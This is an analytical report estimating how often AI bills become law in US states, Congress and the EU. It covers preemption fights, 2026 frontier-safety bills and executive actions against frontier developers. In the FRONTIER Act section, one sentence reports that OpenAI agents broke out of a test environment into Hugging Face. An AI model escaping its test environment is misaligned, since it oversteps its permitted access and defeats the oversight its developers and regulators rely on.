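The passage rate for bills that proposed a mandate is estimated at roughly 8%. The 2.3% in the table is lower because it is a share of all AI bills, most of which didn't propose a mandate. The estimate divides that 2.3% by 30%, the share of bills that Gluck and colleagues classed as obliging industry to do something.

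That share is uncertain because their chart shows 295 bills with obligations for industry and 685 others, 53 short of the 1,033 bills it is supposed to cover. Dividing MultiState's 28 laws by the 295 bills gives 9.5%. The true rate for 2025 is therefore probably between 8% and 10%, depending on how many bills with obligations for industry a complete list would contain.

If about 364 of MultiState's 1,208 AI bills proposed a mandate, then 116 of the remaining 844 became law, a rate of 13.7%. Bills that would bind companies passed a little more than half as often as the rest.

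The 8% estimate already accounts for some dilution, because MultiState classifies laws by their final text, while Gluck and colleagues' share describes bills. A bill that proposed a duty and became law without it therefore counts as a failure. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* gives two examples from health care, Arizona's HB 2175 and Connecticut's SB 10, which became law after legislators removed the AI provisions. Texas's broad AI act, HB 149, counts as a success because it kept some duties on companies, although legislators removed many others. An estimate that starts from 8% needs to discount only for laws like the Texas act, which kept some duties and lost others, since bills that lost every duty are already excluded from the numerator.

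### By topic

MultiState's article on deepfakes has the most useful topic rates, because it gives bills and laws from the same list. It dates from partway through 2025, when the list held 1,080 bills. For comparison, *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), a brief from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, sorts bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures into themes. The totals below are sums of the laws it gives for each state. For two themes it lists only the leading states, so those totals are minimums.

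| Topic | Bills | Laws | Rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible governance | 114 | 44 | 39% | Denford and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 | 18 | 28% | University of Florida's Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| Child safety | 72 | At least 17 | At least 24% | University of Florida's Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| Deepfakes | 301 | 68 | 23% | MultiState, mid-2025 |
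| State government use | 64 | 13 | 20% | MultiState, mid-2025 |
| Transparency and labelling | 91 | 14 | 15% | University of Florida's Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | More than 100 | 14 | Under 14% | Brennen, 1 July 2026 |
| Public-sector governance | 223 | At least 25 | At least 11% | University of Florida's Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| Health care | 83 | 9 | 11% | MultiState, mid-2025 |
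| Consumer protection | 113 | 10 | 9% | University of Florida's Public Utility Center, 2025 |

Deepfake bills have consistently passed at about twice the average rate for AI bills. BSA put their rate at 16% in 2023, compared with 7% for all AI bills. In MultiState's 2025 count it was 23%, compared with just under 11% overall. Deepfake bills also make up more than a quarter of the bills, so they raise the average considerably. At most 50 of the other 779 bills, or about 6%, had become law by the middle of 2025, and their full-year rate is probably between 8% and 9%. An average that includes deepfake bills is therefore too high a starting point for forecasting a bill on another subject.

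Colorado's results also differed by topic. *State Spotlight*, a review by CAID, the University of Denver centre that runs a state AI tracker, lists three Colorado laws on deepfakes from 2024 and 2025. Of three bills to restrict pricing algorithms in the same two years, two failed in the legislature and the governor vetoed the third. According to CAID, the successful bills passed because they addressed a specific harm with identifiable victims, drew on existing law and provoked little industry opposition. Three bills to use AI against wildfires also failed, but because of their cost.

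Bills that impose duties on companies rarely pass, and companion chatbot bills are the main exception. Brennen counted more than 100 of these bills, 14 of which had become law by 1 July 2026. Engine counted nearly 100 bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* also lists nearly 100 bills. The rate of 12% to 14% could still rise, because some of the bills were pending in July. By mid-September, California's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

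Chatbot laws also show how fast a topic can change. Only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed companion chatbot laws in 2025. In 2026 the states that did so included eight where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, so the 2025 rate would have been a poor guide. A count of "chatbot laws" may also give equal weight to very different laws. Oregon's lets individuals sue, one in Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI for certain kinds of emotional support or simulated conversation, and another in Tennessee, SB 1700, only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation.

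The estimates for government institution-building are much further apart. Denford and colleagues' 39% is nearly twice MultiState's rate for state government use and more than three times the Florida minimum. They suggest, plausibly, that these bills do well because they set up ordinary oversight of government operations and face little ideological resistance. But the figure is harder to trust because the same team's earlier analysis found that no bills against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, the largest group, had become law. MultiState had counted 68 deepfake laws by the middle of the same year. A list that misses a category that large may be wrong about others, so 20% is a safer starting rate for a bill on government use.

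### By state

Differences between states are far larger than differences between topics. The most complete set of rates comes from van Erven's report for FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative tracking software. It covers bills on every subject, with results as of 17 August 2026. These are some of its figures:

| State | Bills | Laws | Rate | Year of introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 626 | 436 | 69.7% | 2026 |
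| Utah | 931 | 492 | 52.8% | 2026 |
| Virginia | 2,178 | 1,121 | 51.5% | 2026 |
| Maryland | 2,128 | 881 | 41.4% | 2026 |
| California | 2,247 | 777 | 34.6% | 2025 |
| Texas | 7,274 | 1,206 | 16.6% | 2025 |
| Florida | 792 | 125 | 15.8% | 2026 |
| New York | 16,078 | 1,428 | 8.9% | 2025 |
| Illinois | 5,930 | 494 | 8.3% | 2025 |
| Michigan | 2,210 | 97 | 4.4% | 2025 |
| Massachusetts | 9,957 | 178 | 1.8% | 2025 |
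| Minnesota | 6,939 | 78 | 1.1% | 2025 |

Arkansas is higher than any of these, at 96.7%, but its 2026 session dealt almost entirely with spending bills that had to pass.

A legislature can have a low rate without being hostile to new laws. Colorado's rate is about 62 times Minnesota's, but Colorado enacted fewer than six times as many laws. The rest of the gap is due to Minnesota legislators introducing eleven times as many bills. Where introducing a bill is routine, many bills are only symbolic, and their failure is weak evidence of a serious bill's chances. Companion bills also lower the rate, and so does regularly combining many proposals in one large act.

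The two groups of years aren't fully comparable. In states where bills carry over, van Erven follows 2025 bills for up to two years, but in states she treats as having one-year sessions, she follows 2026 bills for a few months. Michigan and Massachusetts were still in session in August, so their rates could rise, while Minnesota's session had ended.

Van Erven took the figures from FiscalNote's database and spot-checked them only against that database, not against the session totals that legislatures publish. At least one label looks wrong. The report lists New Jersey, at 2.9%, among the states where a bill must pass in 2026 or die, but MultiState says New Jersey began a two-year session in 2026. The report also gives Montana's rate as 48.9% in its table and 51.3% in its text, and only the first matches the bill counts. The overall level is believable, though. Across all the states and the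 District of Columbia, the report counts about 19,800 laws from 122,600 bills, or 16%, close to MultiState's estimate of just under 15% for bills in general. The figures are good enough to tell a state near 50% from one near 5%, but the official session statistics are a better source for a forecast that depends on one state's exact rate.

### Whether AI bills do worse than other bills

On these totals, AI bills seem slightly less likely to pass than bills in general, at 12% against 15% or 16%. Part of the gap may come from the longer period that van Erven allows for bills in two-year sessions. Some could also come from the mix of states, if AI bills are concentrated in legislatures that pass few bills of any kind. A fair comparison would be between AI bills and other bills in the same state.

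In van Erven's report, "digital" bills, which cover AI, privacy and online platforms, made up 2.1% of enacted bills in the 15 states that enacted the most (203 of about 9,800). This is a share of enacted laws, not a passage rate, which would divide the 203 laws by the number of digital bills introduced. The passage rate would be 68% if legislators had introduced 300 digital bills and 7% if they had introduced 3,000, but the share would be 2.1% in both cases.

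Van Erven's passage rates are fairly good evidence that technology bills are not much less likely to pass than other bills, since the rates cover the same 15 states for every topic. She nevertheless takes the low share as a sign that few digital bills have become law so far. The rates run from 20% for trade to 36% for agriculture, with most topics in the 20s and social policy, the largest category, at 25%. Digital bills must therefore have passed at a rate of at least 20%, which implies that there were no more than about 1,000 of them. The evidence is less direct for AI, because an AI model sorted each bill by its main subject, and a bill on AI in hiring went under employment. The sample also leaves out California.

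For a more direct test, four states have enough data to set AI bills beside the state's own rate:

| State | AI bills | AI laws | AI rate | All bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, five topics, 2025 | 41 | 11 | 27% | 16.6% |
| California, two topics, 2025 | 18 | 8 | 44% | 34.6% |
| New York, five topics, 2025 | 76 | 3 to 7 | 4% to 9% | 8.9% |
| Colorado, main AI bills, 2021–2025 | 29 | 13 | 45% | 69.7% |

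The first three rows combine the Florida brief with the totals that Jamison and Palacios Figueroa give for Texas and New York. New York's number of laws is a range because, for some topics, the brief omits states with few laws. California's row covers only government use and child safety because the brief gives the state's number of bills only for those topics. The Colorado row uses CAID's 38 bills with AI as their primary subject, minus the nine from 2026 that were still pending.

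These 164 AI bills produced between 35 and 39 laws, compared with about 40 if they had passed at each state's general rate. AI bills passed at a higher rate than bills in general in Texas and California, a lower rate in Colorado, and about the same or a lower rate in New York. The comparison is crude because Colorado's AI bills go back to 2021, while its general rate is for 2026, and one of its 13 AI laws mostly delayed the Colorado AI Act. Also, many of the bills in the other three states concern deepfakes or government use, and bills on those topics pass easily. Still, nothing here suggests that a bill is much less likely to pass just because it deals with AI.

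The state's own rate is therefore a better starting point than the 12% national average for AI bills, and it can then be adjusted for topic. For example, identical chatbot bills in Maryland and Massachusetts should start from different rates.

### Which states pass AI bills

Denford and colleagues tried to explain the differences between states with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to go with an outcome. Several combinations can lead to the same outcome. A regression would instead estimate the separate effect of each factor, such as income. Researchers first score each state on how far it belongs to a category such as "high-income states", then look for the combinations that cover the most cases.

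The team used six conditions:

- income per person
- success in reducing poverty
- human capital, which includes education and the size of the technology workforce
- the strength of the business environment
- the governor's party
- the party that the state's voters usually favour

The team classified each bill as passed, failed or still active. Too few had passed or failed to study those outcomes directly, so the team looked for conditions associated with bills *not* passing, *not* failing, or remaining active.

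Four state characteristics were associated with bills not passing. The strongest was a weak business environment, followed by low human capital. The others were high income combined with Democratic-leaning voters, and a Democratic governor combined with Republican-leaning voters. Bills in states with low human capital were also less likely to fail, so they tended to stay unresolved. The team suggests that legislators there have fewer local experts to help them refine a bill, and that a strong technology industry slows bills down in rich Democratic states. Rich and highly educated states also had higher failure rates, which the team attributes to more ambitious bills and more crowded agendas.

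These explanations are mostly speculation, as the article often acknowledges. The data are also sparse. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but there are only 50 states, so many combinations describe one state or none. The method also doesn't allow findings to be reversed, so if a weak business environment is associated with bills not passing, it doesn't follow that a strong one gets them passed.

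For forecasting, the analysis's biggest omission is each state's general passage rate. If rich Democratic states introduce more bills of every kind, as New York and Massachusetts do, AI bills would pass less often there even if the technology industry had no influence. The analysis also pools bills on very different subjects and counts bills as active in October, when most legislatures had adjourned.

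*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study, avoids the pooling problem by separating consumer protection bills from economic development bills. In *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in?*, Grossmann interviews one of the researchers and summarises the finding that party alignment and institutional capacity shape where consumer protection policies appear. If so, a condition that helps one kind of AI bill may not help another. The Brookings patterns are reasonable hypotheses, but they don't justify adjusting a forecast by any particular amount.

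### Fewer states with new AI laws in 2026

In Brennen's count, 39 states had enacted at least one AI law in 2025 by 1 July, compared with 29 by the same date in 2026. The number of laws fell by a much smaller proportion, from 121 to 109.

Brennen suggests federal pressure as the explanation. The December 2025 presidential order that created a task force against state AI laws also raised the possibility of withholding broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. If this pressure deterred legislators, the effect might have been stronger in Republican-led states or in states with more broadband money at stake. Brennen tested both ideas and found no simple pattern.

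About 61% of the states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law in 2026, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. These percentages are consistent with 14 of 23 states and 11 of 16. Three of the Republican-controlled states, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, held no regular session in 2026. Without them, the Republican figure is 14 of 20, or 70%, about the same as the Democratic figure.

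States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for states without. A gap in this direction is consistent with federal pressure, but much of it came from California, which was counted among the states without new laws. Brennen expected California to enact an AI law soon, and it has since done so. Counting it among the states with laws changes the averages to about $780 million for states with laws and $874 million for those without. (Brennen reverses these two figures, but that is inconsistent with the national total.) The group without laws also includes Texas, which has the largest allocation of any state and had no legislative session in which to pass a law.

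Legislative calendars are a simpler explanation for part of the drop. The four states that meet only in odd-numbered years (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) all passed AI bills in 2025. If all four were among Brennen's 39 states, the count for the other 46 states fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, a drop of six instead of ten.

Legislative calendars also affect comparisons of the number of laws between years. Those four states passed at least 27 AI bills in 2025, according to the Florida brief. NYU's list is different, but if it includes a similar number from those states, the other 46 went from about 94 laws by July 2025 to 109 a year later. The number of AI laws probably rose in the states that could legislate in both years.

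States also kept introducing AI bills. Engine found them in 45 of the 46 states whose legislatures met. ABC News, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, found that nearly every state with an active session had introduced bills to regulate AI (CCIA (2026)).

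Some of the remaining six states may have been late. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on 1 July, ten were still in session and four had no regular session, so only seven had met and finished without passing one. Even if all ten passed one, the total would be 39 states, seven fewer than at the end of 2025. The states that didn't meet would account for four of those seven.

Saturation could also have reduced the number of states with a new law, even without federal pressure. Restrictions on deepfakes were the easiest AI laws to pass in 2025, and a state that has already passed one has less reason to pass another. Brennen doesn't test this explanation. He finds that legislators turned toward child safety and consumer protection, which fits either saturation or federal pressure. He links the move to child safety partly to the order, which exempted that subject from its call to override state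 laws.

A fall of six among 46 states is also small enough that ordinary variation between years could account for much of it. The fall from 39 to 29 is a weak reason to lower the starting rate in a forecast about one state. It matters more for forecasting how many states will pass an AI law in a given year, where the first thing to check is how many state legislatures will meet.

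## Starting rates in the US Congress, and federal rules made without a statute

Congress enacts a smaller share of its bills than almost any state legislature. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), members introduced 19,315 measures and completed 275, or 1.4%, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. That puts Congress between Massachusetts and Minnesota, at the bottom of van Erven's list. The rate for bills alone is a little higher, because LegiScan's total appears to include resolutions that could never become law.

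The 118th Congress enacted the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), which used data from the public affairs firm Quorum. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, puts the total at 274 laws, compared with 443 in 2017–2018 and 504 in 2003–2004. The 117th Congress, in 2021 and 2022, enacted 362 public laws from 17,823 measures, or 2%. The recent rate is therefore between 1% and 2%.

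Rates measured partway through a Congress are much lower than final rates. By 26 March 2024, the 118th Congress had enacted 42 of 11,877 bills, or 0.4%, according to PolitiFact's *Is the current Congress the least productive*. About 85% of its laws came in the following nine months. The 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027, had enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, up to late June 2026. That is 0.6% of the 16,767 introductions counted by LegiScan. Legis1 thinks the 119th could overtake the 118th, but also reports that earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals after this point. Doubling 101 would give only about 200 laws, fewer than the 118th enacted, so overtaking it would take a late surge like the one in 2024. The final rate will probably be between 1% and 1.5%.

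### How many AI bills Congress has passed

| Congress | AI bills | Laws | Rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th (2023–2024) | 392 | At least 4 | At least 1.0% | Stanford HAI |
| 118th (2023–2024) | More than 150 | 0 | 0% | Brennan Center, from VCU RISE |
| 119th (incomplete) | 145 | 1 | 0.7% | Legis1 |

The first row comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly collection of AI statistics. It counts 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, and reports that four passed in 2024, not counting any that passed in 2023. For the 117th Congress, the report supports only a rough estimate. The 2024 total was almost three times the 2022 total, so members introduced something like 75 to 80 AI bills in 2022.

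The second row is the source of the common claim that Congress passed none of the more than 150 AI bills of 2023 and 2024. VCU RISE, the Virginia Commonwealth University institute behind one of the state counts, repeats the claim and credits it to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute. Stanford's count of four laws doesn't contradict it, because Stanford and the Brennan Center counted different things. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* covers bills that are mainly about AI, such as those that would restrict its use, require transparency or create an oversight body. Stanford searches for legislation that contains the words "artificial intelligence", so its count includes large acts on other subjects that have a section on AI. The claim is plausible for bills mainly about AI, but wrong if it means that Congress enacted nothing on AI in those two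 years.

The Brennan figure is the better starting rate for a bill that would regulate AI directly. None of the 150 bills it covers became law, so Laplace's rule gives an estimated passage rate of 0.7%, with a 95% interval that reaches 2.4%. Other bills pass about 1% or 2% of the time, which is within that interval, so the evidence doesn't show that AI bills do worse in Congress.

The third row needs more care because its count of 145, from Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*, is undated and certainly out of date. The *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), lists more than 30 technology proposals that members introduced that month, at least 20 of them about AI. Adding bills without adding laws lowers the rate, although many of the new bills had only a few months to pass.

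Attention to AI in Congress has grown far faster than the number of AI laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. It also counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 through 2025, an average of 2.5 a year. The previous edition counted 27 through 2024, but Stanford has since changed its method.

### Stand-alone laws and defense acts

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the clearest recent case of a stand-alone federal law that deals with AI, and is presumably the one success in Legis1's count. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. The removal requirement is a private-sector mandate, but it applies to sites that host images, and the act places no safety duty on the developers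 of AI models.

Other AI bills have passed one chamber. The House passed the Consumer Safety Technology Act in July 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. It would have a consumer protection agency test AI in its own work. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). An earlier version passed the Senate in July 2024 but died in the House.

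Most federal AI legislation passes as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress enacts every year to set military policy. Members attach other proposals to it because it is almost certain to pass. The Advancing American AI Act, which covers how federal agencies use AI, became law this way in December 2022. The defense act for 2026 has provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

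The House version of the act for 2027 passed by 216 votes to 212. Lau and colleagues report that it would have the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons to preserve human command responsibility. Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced a stand-alone bill with a similar purpose, H.R. 9729, in the same month. If the provision becomes law and the separate bill dies in committee, a tracker will count the bill as a failure even though its main idea was largely enacted.

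Stanford treats each defense act as one law, however many AI proposals it contains, and warns that this may undercount. The effect on the rate can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Congress had enacted one of 145 AI bills on its own and put the text of ten others into a defense act:

- Stand-alone laws only: 1 ÷ 145 = 0.7%
- The defense act as one more law: 2 ÷ 146 = 1.4%
- Each proposal that became law: 11 ÷ 145 = 7.6%

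The last figure is the rate at which proposals become law in any form, which is what forecasters usually want to know. Measuring it directly would require comparing the text of every AI bill with that of each defense act. The higher rate also applies to only some proposals. A plan to report AI incidents inside the Pentagon fits easily in a defense act, while a duty on private developers has to overcome objections from other committees and from industry.

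### What happened to federal privacy law

Congress has considered too few serious AI safety bills to show how often they become law, so comprehensive privacy bills, which have a longer history, are a useful comparison. Like AI safety bills, they place duties on technology companies across the economy and raise the question of whether a federal law should override state ones.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act never got a vote of the full House, even though members of both parties wrote it and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. California's leaders objected that it would override their state's privacy law, and the chair of the Senate committee that would have handled it thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

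In April 2024 the same senator, Democrat Maria Cantwell, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, published a joint draft called the American Privacy Rights Act. The chairs' agreement removed the obstacle that had held up the earlier bill in the Senate. But House Republican leaders opposed the new bill, and the House committee cancelled its June markup just before it was due to start. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended.

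Two failures are too few to establish a rate. Laplace's rule gives 25%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 71%, which is too wide to be much use. Adding ten imaginary cases that pass at the 1.4% class's rate instead gives 1.2%, which is probably too low, since most bills in that class had no committee chair behind them. As a judgment, 3% to 10% per Congress seems reasonable for a broad, bipartisan mandate on technology companies.

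The two privacy bills are more useful for showing what stopped them. Each had to specify whether it would override state law and whether individuals could sue, and every compromise that won over some members lost others. The TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed one widely condemned harm and didn't require states to give up their own laws. A federal AI safety bill that overrides state laws looks much more like the privacy bills.

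### Attempts to override state AI laws by statute

Supporters of preemption have tried to pass it by attaching it to must-pass bills, and have also proposed it in standalone bills.

| Date | Proposal | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation | Budget bill | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Block on state AI laws | Defense act for 2026 | Republicans dropped it |
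| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, three-year preemption | Discussion draft | Sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, preemption on frontier safety | Its own bill | Referred to committee |

Adding a proposal to a must-pass bill helps only if few people would fight to remove it. The budget bill was a good choice for the ban because the Senate could pass it under special rules that require only a simple majority, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. The second attempt failed after the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the measure controversial and acknowledged that both sides held firm positions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

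In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a narrower version. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate.

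The June 2026 House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined preemption of state laws with federal duties on developers. It also covered AI literacy, the workforce and technical standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In DLA Piper's reading, the preemption could reach all three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The law firm also found that the draft included several older bipartisan bills, among them the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent basis in law.

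The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. It also expected opposition from both parties, which is how the privacy bills had lost support.

Preemption also links federal and state forecasts. If Congress enacts a bill like this one, some state duties will end the day the federal ones begin, so a developer is less likely to face some binding rule than if federal and state outcomes were independent.

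### The frontier safety bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced at least four significant bills on frontier AI between July and September 2026.

| Bill | Main requirement | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061 | A framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and voluntary incident reports | 21 July |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Risk frameworks, outside assessments and emergency federal orders | 23 July |
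| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Developers must be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | 23 July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on AI far beyond human ability | September |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the four. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, licensed private verifiers would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026),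 from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, names the bill's six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a September markup. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Center Square, a news service, found that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber.

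Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's proposed ban goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The proposal had not become law by early December, when Sanders again called for a ban in a Senate speech.

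All four bills expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. With a month left, each probably has well below a 1% chance of being enacted under its current bill number. The FRONTIER Act has slightly better odds than the others because its bipartisan sponsors could try to attach it to a year-end bill, though the record on preemption suggests someone would try to remove it.

Failed proposals can return later. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. PYMNTS (2026), a business news site, described another broad AI bill, by Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu, as a placeholder for the new session, partly because several House committees would each have to approve their sections. Repeated attempts raise the chance that a proposal eventually becomes law. A proposal with a 5% chance in each Congress would have a chance of 1 − 0.95³,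 or about 14%, over three Congresses, assuming that its sponsors keep trying and its prospects don't change.

Its prospects may well change in January. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They will choose the committee chairs, and Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. But a bill will still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and it will also need the president's support (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank). The administration prefers light regulation. The change of control should raise the odds of a hearing or a committee vote much more than the odds of a strict law.

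### Federal rules that never were bills

Federal agencies can make rules that bind companies without a new statute, using powers Congress gave them years ago. They introduced 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. Congress passed four AI laws in 2024.

The most direct federal constraint on frontier developers so far also came from an agency. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Read alone, the order appeared to place no new obligation on developers.

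Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreign countries and people, and it needed no new legislation to do so. The department lifted the controls around the start of July, and Anthropic restored the models.

Other developers then complied with requests. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the models. A White House official said that no permission was "required or granted". In July, CNBC reported that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access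 to frontier AI models* (2026)).

The framework that followed in August applied to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempted US models that anyone can download. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) found that industry executives thought it risky to skip the voluntary tests, particularly if safety concerns came up after a release. The framework's text was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

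The export controls were the only compulsory measure, so only they should count as a binding constraint. They still don't meet the definition of enforceable law, because Congress didn't enact them as a rule on AI safety. OpenAI's delay and the August tests were voluntary, though the company had just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks.

A forecast built from bills misses all of this. There was no bill number to follow and no hearing or markup to raise the estimate in advance. If the question is whether the federal government will compel a frontier developer to do something, the forecast has to include both routes:

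P(any binding constraint) = 1 − (1 − P(new statute)) × (1 − P(order under existing law))

With invented chances of 2% for a statute and 20% for an order, the chance of at least one is 21.6%. Counting only bills would give 2%. The formula treats the two routes as independent, but a crisis could make both more likely, and a successful order could make Congress feel less need to act. The chance of an order is also hard to estimate because one forced withdrawal is a very small sample.

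### How long such rules last

The export controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. An executive order can last longer, but any president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety lasted just under 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo because repealing it takes another act of Congress, which is difficult to pass.

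Even after the Commerce Department lifts export controls, it can impose them again for as long as the statute that authorises them stands. Developers know that, so the threat of new controls may affect their behaviour for much longer than the original controls did.

The wording of a forecast question therefore matters even more for executive action than for bills. The question "Will a federal order force a developer to withdraw a frontier model at any time in 2026?" resolved yes in June. A version that asked only about 31 December could still resolve no, and the order would not count towards a question about a new statute.

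## Starting rates in the European Union

The European Union adopts about 90% of the laws that the European Commission proposes, while the US Congress enacts 1% to 2% of its bills. Most of that gap comes from who can propose laws. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but in the EU normally only the Commission can propose a law, and the ideas it drops before that stage don't count as proposals.

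The Commission makes few legislative proposals. Between July 2019 and July 2024 it made 468 under the ordinary legislative procedure, about 94 a year, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. In 2025 alone, Michigan's legislators introduced more than four times as many bills as the Commission proposed in those five years.

The closest EU equivalent of an ordinary US bill is a request that the Commission propose a law. Parliament made such a request in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed two years later would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove their case.

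Forecasting an idea that the Commission hasn't yet proposed takes an extra step:

P(law) = P(Commission proposes it) × P(adopted | proposed)

If the first factor were 20%, a 90% adoption rate would give a forecast of 18%. No EU statistic measures the first factor, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the Commission's work programme and public commitments.

### How many proposals become law

The 2019–2024 Parliament inherited 130 unfinished ordinary files, and the Commission added its 468. By the end of the term, Parliament and the Council had signed 415 files into law and the Commission had withdrawn 43. Dividing 415 by 468 gives 89%, but this isn't a true passage rate, because some of the 415 were proposals from before 2019. These rates are easier to interpret:

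| What the rate measures | Files | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, out of all files adopted or withdrawn | 415 of 458 | 91% |
| The same, without files agreed without trilogues | 297 of 340 | 87% |
| Adopted by the end of the term, out of all files open during it | 415 of 598 | 69% |

The first rate is the best starting point for a question with no deadline. It is probably a little high because it ignores pending files, and files that have stalled for years are less likely to pass. The second rate leaves out the 118 files that needed no trilogues, the usual three-way negotiations. Many of those files were emergency measures on Brexit or COVID-19, or minor technical changes. Leaving out all 118 lowers the rate only slightly, so easy files don't explain why it is high.

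The third rate shows how much a deadline matters. Subtracting the adopted and withdrawn files from the 598 leaves 140 unresolved, though published counts of open files in July 2024 range from about 120 to 174.

Data from an earlier period give a similar failure rate. *Responsive Withdrawal?* (Reh, Bressanelli and Koop, 2020) covers 1,288 ordinary files from 2006 to 2018. The Commission announced that it would withdraw 149 of them but kept eight, so it withdrew about 141, or 11%. Some of the others were still pending when the data ended.

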